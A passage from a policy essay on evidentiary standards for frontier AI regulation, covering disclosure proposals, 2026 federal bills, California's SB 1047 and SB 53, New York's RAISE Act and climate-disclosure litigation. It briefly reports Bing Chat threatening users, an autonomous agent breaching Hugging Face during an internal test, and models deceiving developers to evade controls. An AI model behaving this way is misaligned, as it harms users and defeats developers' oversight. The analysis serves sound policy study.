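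Developers also control much of the evidence. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems, but according to Casper and colleagues it never published a report on what had caused them. Some legal guides even advise companies not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer may later show the document to a jury.

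An example with invented numbers shows how much selective publication could distort the record. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous and developers' own tests always reveal it. If developers publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 20% of the alarming ones, the public will see 81 safe models and 2 dangerous ones, and dangerous models will seem about a quarter as common as they are. The unpublished rosiglitazone trials left a similar gap in the record until a lawsuit forced their release.

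Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 process rules, grouped here by purpose.

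| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Building government expertise | An institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Describing the model | Registration; intended uses and basic facts such as scale; computing resources |
| Finding dangers | The developer's own risk assessment; an independent one; a plan to reduce risks; monitoring after release; incident reports |
| Keeping control | Documents on security; documents on shutdown procedures |
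| Making the documents matter | Redacted copies for the public and full ones for regulators; court powers to compare a developer's documents with its peers'; protection for whistleblowers |
| Tracing outputs | Labels on AI-generated content |

By their count, the EU had adopted nine of these in full and five in part as of February 2025. The UK and the United States had only the institute, though the United States also had proposals for partial versions of two others.

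The list is a good answer to anyone who would delay disclosure until the evidence improves. But "process" is a broader category than "disclosure". Casper and colleagues mention "staged deployments" as one of the heavier requirements when they defend the list against the charge that it is too burdensome. Staged deployment isn't among the 15 measures, and it is a restriction because it limits who can use a model.

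They also take the drawbacks of disclosure a little too lightly. Registration has almost none, but a detailed report on how a model helps people grow viruses could itself help someone grow one. Redacting the report reduces that risk but tells the public less. A duty to report alarming results, without a duty to test, would give developers a reason not to test. The list avoids this by requiring the tests too.

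Another objection is that disclosure leads to more regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that, if so, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how alarming the information would have to be to justify regulation, and none of the 15 measures specifies a result that should lead a government to restrict a model.

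### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues suspect that some calls for more evidence are a delaying tactic, and they invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which are hard to tell apart. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain for drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

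That does not make Lofgren wrong, because the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence, while Lofgren was objecting to a lack of it. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had accepted the link the year before. The fossil-fuel case is a closer parallel. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage from global warming and to the ozone layer before anyone detected it. Those predictions led people to look for the damage. Still, anyone who picks only cases in which the warning proved right will conclude that governments should always act early. The FDA's restriction of rosiglitazone is a counterexample.

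The more specific accusation is about conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues found that five of the statement's 17 authors had undisclosed links to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the statement's authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers deserved to know about these links, especially when judging how strict a "high" standard should be. The links do not affect whether the argument is valid, however, and the statement also asks for transparency rules that would apply to some of the same companies.

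### Before or after the first harm

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and others returned to the subject in *Science* with *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argues that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it. This position brings the two academic groups close to agreement on disclosure, but leaves open whether a government may restrict a model before anyone has seen it do harm.

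Even on this point, the academics disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 statement ends by calling for a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions, including demonstrated harms but also "specific model capabilities", which a test can reveal before they hurt anyone. Bommasani and colleagues also expected much more powerful and risky models "in the near future", and wanted warnings early enough to prevent devastating consequences. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying a restriction, but they object that the blueprint is too vague for anyone to tell when it is finished.

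Casado disagrees with both groups, since he treats the absence of visible harm as a sign that AI is safe. Waiting for harm is reasonable with scams or clumsy deepfakes, because they come in many small cases that a government can count and respond to. It is a poor policy against an engineered epidemic, where the first case might be the catastrophe. The main disagreement is therefore whether a laboratory result counts as evidence of risk. Anyone who never accepts laboratory results as evidence will restrict a model only after the first disaster, whatever their standard of proof.

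### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a way to make such a blueprint concrete. Under an if-then commitment, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will delay release, or even development, until certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when models will become dangerous can agree to such a commitment because it requires little until the condition is met. For example, a sceptic who expects no model to help novices grow viruses gives up almost nothing by promising to restrict one that does.

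But naming a capability does not settle how strong the evidence for it has to be. Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that raises novices' pass rate on the virus problems by at least 20 percentage points. With the 100 volunteers, the gap was 18 points (62 per cent against 44), with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 37. The developer may release the model if the commitment refers to the measured gap, or if restriction requires proof that the gap is at least 20 points. But if release requires proof that the gap is less than 20 points, the developer must restrict it, because the interval includes gaps of up to 37 points.

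A commitment can also have more than one trigger. Since reporting is usually less of a burden than halting work, a developer should have to report at a lower level of capability than the level at which it must halt work. The gap also gives the government time to prepare. If a developer had to report only on reaching the 20-point mark, officials would first learn of the problem when they already had to act on it. A report at 10 points might give them one model generation to prepare.

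Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), propose a series of such triggers. They break a dangerous capability into precursors and sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as internal tests revealed it, and the institute would protect the information more tightly in zones nearer the line. For the virus problems, an early precursor might be explaining why a cell culture died. This gives useful warning if the precursors come before the dangerous capability, but a new model that gained several of them at once could pass through the early zones between tests.

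Licensing goes furthest in putting the burden of proof on the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licences for frontier models alongside safety standards and duties to register and report. A developer would need a licence before deploying a model, much as a drug company needs the FDA's approval before selling a drug.

The burden of proof also affects which tests developers run. If a model gives novices no help at all, a trial with 50 people in each group would have only about an even chance of proving that the gap between the groups is below 20 points, while a trial with 200 in each group would have about a 98 per cent chance. A developer that needs a licence would therefore want the larger trial. If the government has to prove the danger, the developer would do better with a small trial, because an inconclusive result leaves the model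 on the market. The drawback of a licence is that the regulator needs to know what would count as proof of safety. The FDA can ask for well-controlled trials of a drug, but there is no equally accepted test for a general-purpose model. A licence based on a poor test could keep useful models off the market or let dangerous ones through.

### Federal proposals in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. They would have had to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors every six months, and disclose before each release which risks they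 had assessed and what they had found. The draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build models. The two then split it into smaller bills and reworked its safety rules as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a rival plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026) in the same month as the FRONTIER Act. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

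| Proposal | Who must disclose | What triggers a restriction | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing |
| ARI's plan | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in a year | An emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court | "Substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm |
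| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators of systems with over $100 million in training compute and, if they offer the system to others, at least $500 million in revenue from it | An incident, followed by an order from the Department of Homeland Security | Officials must first consult the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers above a compute threshold | Release before government testing | No evidence of danger; the threshold is enough |

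The disclosure duties mostly depend on the size of the model or the company, and the government does not need to show that a particular model is dangerous. They resemble OSHA's general finding about hazardous chemicals in this respect. Incident reports are the exception. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), within 72 hours of knowing enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

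To restrict a model under the same bill, the Secretary of Commerce must find that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without real human oversight, or evading control. The Secretary therefore has to prove a risk, as OSHA had to with benzene, but could act even if the harm would probably never happen. The requirement that the risk be imminent is weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that could help someone build a weapon next year arguably poses a present risk, though a court might disagree.

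The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If courts borrowed that definition, the Secretary could halt a model on about the same strength of evidence that obliges a developer to report an incident. Halting and reporting would still require proof of different things, and it is much easier to establish that someone stole a model's weights than that the model might soon contribute to 50 deaths.

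The definition of catastrophic risk also includes a version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer could use this exclusion if a textbook offers similar information, but not if only a rival's chatbot does. If other foundation models counted as sources, each company could excuse its own model by citing its competitors' models.

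ARI's standard sounds similar but is stricter in one respect. "Substantial evidence" was not a demanding standard in the disability case, but ARI would require the government to show present or imminent severe harm, while the FRONTIER Act requires only a risk of it. A judge would also get involved sooner. Under ARI's plan, the government has to petition a court within 72 hours, and the order stays in force while the court decides, up to a fixed limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before completing the full finding. That order can last up to 45 days without court review, unless the developer brings a constitutional claim. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. A judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

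These time limits make the orders less of a commitment than a permanent ban, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for them. The orders are still expensive for a developer whose competitors may release a better model within those 90 days.

ARI relies on emergency orders less than the table suggests. Every developer would have to state in its own safety plan which test results would make it stop and, separately, at what point it would notify the government. Federal minimum standards would keep developers from weakening these if-then commitments. If people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants work to halt until they resolve the dispute. That puts the burden of proof on the developer in disputed cases, where it matters most. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and under ARI's proposal they would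 never be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection would partly remove the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, which worried Casper and colleagues.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill bars developers from selling a model until the government has tested it, so it restricts deployment without requiring evidence of danger. Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how long the tests take. The White House has taken a less formal route. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that it issued an executive order in early June 2026 asking for early access to models. ARI claims that the administration now regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face restrictions with no stated standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act would end this for imminent catastrophic risks by making its emergency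 orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a trigger based on incidents can be too narrow. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require reporting only if an incident happens outside structured testing and involves a system that the company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach.

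None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act was in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote in December was possible, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that House Republicans still hoped to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress met on 3 January.

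Democrats won both chambers in November, which gives Trahan less reason to compromise. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose their use of AI systems to build new models and submit that use to audits.

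## State laws on frontier AI: from deployment bans to disclosure

The California and New York legislatures each passed a bill that would have banned the release of a frontier model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York repealed its ban before it took effect. Both states now have laws that mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

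### SB 1047's ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

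The developer could not release the model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The developer also could not use such a model internally except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The bill did not define "unreasonable" or attach a probability to it. In negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what it would cost to avoid. This test is close to the cost model, so a small chance of enormous harm could have been enough to make a risk unreasonable. If the state's Attorney General had sued, the state would presumably have had to show that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable, but not that the harm itself was likely. OSHA's burden of proof in the benzene case had the same form.

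Besides the result of the virus problems, a developer deciding whether it could release its model would have had to consider whether its safeguards stopped novices from getting the model's help, and whether an ordinary person could find the same information elsewhere, because the bill excluded harms from such information. In an ambiguous case, the developer would have decided first, and the Attorney General could then have challenged the decision in court and sought an injunction. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training ($10 million for a $100 million training run), and 30 per cent for later violations.

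SB 1047 would also have produced much of the evidence for such a case. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and pay for an independent audit every year from 2026.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wrote that any Californian approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", without saying how strong the evidence had to be.

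More specifically, he objected to the scope of SB 1047. It selected models by cost and computing power, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and he feared this would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

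This objection is reasonable when applied to the bill's paperwork requirements but weaker when applied to its ban. Computing power determined which developers had to investigate, while the ban applied only if a model posed an unreasonable risk. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to cover more models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. His two decisions are consistent if a crude measure of size is good enough for deciding who must disclose but not for deciding who should face liability for releasing a model. Newsom did not explain his decisions this way, though Casper and colleagues hold a similar view.

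Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that people are already trying to cause the harms SB 1047 addressed, such as shutting down the electricity grid, and that the question is whether AI models should make this easier. He had a point about risk, but attempts made without AI don't show how much a model would help, which was the disputed part of the evidence.

### "Trust but verify"

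Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on what California should do instead. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill but set out eight principles for legislators. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had also worked on the 2024 statement calling for a high evidentiary standard.

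The working group counted simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. It did so because it thought the science of testing AI was too immature to give priority to randomized trials, as evidence-based policy in medicine often does. By this standard, a legislator may act on the virus problems, which Casado would probably dismiss as hypothetical.

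The group found that developers disclose too little about their data, safety practices, pre-release tests and the effects of their models after release. It recommended that developers publish more, and that states protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. It also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, since no safety policy will prevent every accident.

It summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies would describe how they manage risks, drawing on knowledge that governments lack, and independent experts would check their claims. Legislators have found it much easier to pass disclosure requirements than requirements for independent checks.

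### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

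| Duty | Who must comply | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Computing power and revenue |
| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The same release |
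| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Discovery of an incident |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement |

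Catastrophic risk has the same definition as in the federal FRONTIER Act, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Developers can put the information about a release in a system card, which they already tend to publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

Only the duty to report incidents depends on evidence that something has gone wrong. The other duties depend on size, computing power or the release of a model, so a developer whose model could not help anyone grow a virus files the same documents as one whose model could. This makes sense if the documents cost little to produce, because the state needs them to find out which models are dangerous. Most of the documents describe the company's own tests and plans, which should make the disclosure requirements easier to defend under the First Amendment than the glyphosate label.

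The framework is the closest thing to a deployment restriction that California has kept. In it, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before release. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. If the framework includes a promise much like one of Karnofsky's if-then commitments, such as not to release any model that raises novices' pass rate on the virus problems by 20 points, the state can enforce it.

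But the developer chooses the capability, the test and the strength of evidence, and can revise all three. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. The text does not appear to stop a company from raising its limit to 30 points, releasing the model the next day and explaining the change four weeks later. The penalties also give companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises a trial with 200 volunteers in each group breaks the law if it recruits only 50, though the same trial would probably satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing".

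SB 53's duty to report incidents is much narrower than SB 1047's would have been. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, the theft of a model's weights demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, developers must report such a theft, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They don't have to report deception that a test was designed to elicit.

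SB 53's reporting rules could miss incidents that a government would want to hear about. When OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face in July 2026, no injuries were reported, so OpenAI might have had to report the breach under SB 53 only if the agent had deceived the company in the way described above. Requiring an injury makes sense for compensation but not for a warning system, because thefts and escapes that hurt nobody are the least harmful chance to learn.

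Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law is tougher on companies that punish whistleblowers. It protects employees who work on these risks if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows that speaking up more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. California's legislature set a higher standard of proof for employers than the Supreme Court did in the overtime case, but only in disputes about retaliation.

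The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the concessions legislators made to meet objections. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Only large developers face the penalty, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so the penalty for a single violation would cost it less than delaying a profitable release.

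### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called such duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks.

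New York dropped its deployment ban before it took effect. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeal the original article and replace it with one modelled on California's law. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, final |
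|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No | Every year | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final act still contains one restriction, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's dangers. The act no longer bars a company from releasing a model that appears dangerous in the company's own tests.

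New York left itself more room than California to tighten its rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer them and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California gave its emergency office no comparable power. However, Cooley notes that New York removed its protections for whistleblowers.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Illinois's SB 315 as recently approved and reports that it requires third-party checks. A Michigan bill would do the same but was far from passing. California's and New York's laws only require large developers to disclose how much they involved outsiders. Sources differ on when New York dropped its audit requirement. Cooley attributes the change to the 2026 amendments, while CSIS suggests that the requirement was removed from the bill before Hochul signed it.

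A compliance audit and an independent test of the model can reveal different things. Suppose the developer first gave the virus problems to 60 other volunteers, found a larger gap between the groups, and left that result out of its report. An auditor with access to the developer's records could find the missing trial, but could judge whether a gap of 18 points is too large only if the developer's framework or the law set a limit. An independent tester could produce a new estimate of the gap, but might never learn about the missing trial.

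Audits also need competent auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give the AI auditing industry, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called nascent, time to grow. That is a reason to phase audits in but hardly a reason to drop them, because few firms will train AI auditors if no law requires audits.

### Does disclosure without required tests produce evidence?

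Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that disclosure achieves very little. SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety practices, but not to prove that they work. It doesn't define an adequate assessment, require any particular test, or ban the release of a model that fails. The article points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

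Disclosure was not enough in these examples, but it may still have helped, since nobody knows how bad the crash or the obesity would have been without it. The article also overstates the contrast with SB 1047 by describing it as a ban on models that failed defined safety tests. SB 1047 left developers to write their own testing procedures too, so reviving it would attach consequences to a dangerous result without settling which test a developer has to run.

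The criticism is nevertheless right about tests. Suppose one developer runs the trial with 100 volunteers and reports the 31 and 22 passes. A rival runs no trial and reports that its experts consider the risk low. If each has followed its own framework, both have probably complied with SB 53. A reader comparing the reports would worry more about the first developer's model, even if the rival's were more dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised a version of this problem when it noted that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can seem safer than others when they are not.

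The best argument for disclosure is that it changes what the state has to prove. To enforce SB 1047's ban, the Attorney General would have needed evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the state can win by showing that a company's public statement about catastrophic risk was materially misleading, and the company's own files may be enough to show that.

Even the ban on misleading statements depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a company announces that it found no meaningful uplift, and its only evidence is the trial with 100 volunteers. It can point out that the difference was not statistically significant, and the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may protect it. With 200 people in each group and the same pass rates, 124 would pass with the model and 88 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand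 trials, so the company's statement would be much harder to defend. A company that runs small trials therefore has less to disclose and less to fear from the ban.

The rosiglitazone register partly supports both sides. It revealed a possible danger without restricting the drug, but only because GlaxoSmithKline had run the trials, and drug law gave it strong reasons to run them. AI developers would have similar reasons if states set a minimum size for trials like the one on the virus problems and required developers to keep the answers. Neither rule would restrict anyone's model, and a duty to test is worthwhile even when there is very little evidence of danger.

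Information can also lead to a restriction under another law. According to CSIS, Anthropic's model Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, which led the White House to consider requiring government review and then settle for voluntary early access. But on 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. State disclosure laws gave no one that power, so a state official who had learned of the same capability from a filing could not have used SB 53 to limit access.

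The public will also learn only slowly how California's law is working. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymise them, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and developers, but only the legislature can change those definitions.

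### When a report helps an attacker

A detailed report on an AI model might help an attacker, a risk that chemical data sheets mostly don't carry. A worker who reads that phenol damages the liver can avoid it, and few readers will use the information to hurt someone. With the AI report, an attacker would learn which model to try from the pass rates on the virus problems, and might learn how to do the work from the individual answers. An account of how testers got past the safeguards could help him get the same answers from the model himself.

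The cost model gives a rough estimate of how much harm publication could add. In the earlier example, the probability of a real hazard after a positive test was 0.5, and the harm was 1,000 units. Suppose that publishing every detail would increase the harm from a real hazard by a tenth, or 100 units. Publication then adds 50 units of expected harm. If the government first restricts the AI model and so removes four fifths of the harm, publication adds only 10 units. After a negative test, when the probability of a hazard is about 0.012, publication adds about 1 unit even without a restriction. Alarming results are therefore the most dangerous to publish in full, and it can be safer to restrict the AI model before publishing them.

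Any law that lets developers remove dangerous details can bias the public record. If developers publish reassuring results in full and black out alarming ones, the bias is the same as if they had never reported the alarming ones. California uses three forms of disclosure to manage this trade-off.

| | Full public report | Redacted public report | Confidential report to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
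| Use in SB 53 | Basic facts about a released model | Frameworks and risk assessments, where publication would be harmful | Incidents, and risks from internal use |
| Who can check it | Anyone | Anyone, except for the missing passages | Officials with access |
| Help to an attacker | Potentially large if it describes methods | Small, if the developer removes the right passages | Small, unless it leaks |
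| Main weakness | Developers may avoid recording dangerous details | The developer decides what to remove | The public cannot tell whether officials responded |

Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents as necessary to protect public safety, national security, their own cybersecurity or their trade secrets. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The explanation is valuable because it may reveal that the developer had something alarming to hide. Readers learn more from a company that says it removed two pages about a test "to protect public safety" than from one that never mentions the test. Trade secrets are a more doubtful reason for redaction, because a company can have a commercial interest in hiding a result that is embarrassing but useless to an attacker.

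SB 1047 had a better way to check whether a company's redactions were justified. It gave the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol and audit report on request, and exempted both from the state's public records law. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but does not expressly give officials the right to see it, so the Attorney General would presumably have to rely on general investigative powers. Restoring the right of access would reveal nothing to attackers if the state kept the documents secure, and would make it riskier for a company to use public safety as an excuse for redacting text.

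Confidential reports matter most for models that a company is using internally but has not released. The public has no system card for such a model, and the model may already be able to evade its developer's controls. SB 53 therefore requires the regular summaries of risk from internal use, exempts them from public records requests, and limits access to staff who need to know. The act expressly lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. An alarming summary could therefore reach an emergency office that has no power under SB 53 to stop the company from using the model, and no clear permission to warn anyone who has that power.

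## Disclosure laws in court: climate risk and AI training data

The First Amendment limits what a state can make companies report, as well as the warnings it can require on their labels. Two recent cases in the Ninth Circuit test those limits, one about greenhouse gases and climate risk and the other about the data developers use to train AI models. In both, the judges focused more on evidence that the disclosure would be useful than on evidence of danger. How much they required of the state depended largely on whether companies had to report facts or make predictions.

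### Emissions and climate risk

Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote the first, SB 253. It requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their Scope 1, 2 and 3 greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers.

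The second law, SB 261, would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* (2025), they would also have to describe steps to reduce those risks. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

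The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024, arguing that both laws violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. In August 2025 Otis Wright, a federal district judge in Los Angeles, refused to block either law. Alston & Bird (2025) reports that he considered emissions figures, including Scope 3, purely factual and uncontroversial, so they qualified for the lenient *Zauderer* test. He reasoned that a figure does not become controversial just because it will change some readers' opinion of the company. He applied intermediate scrutiny to the climate-risk reports, because a company's assessment of how events will affect it is "more than factual information".

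The Ninth Circuit took a stricter view, by two votes to one, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026. The business groups had asked for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues, so the judges decided only which side was likely to win.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech. They contain facts about a company's own operations, which investors can use when deciding where to invest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of the reports to "product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns. The law does not require companies to accept blame for their emissions or to endorse California's climate policy.

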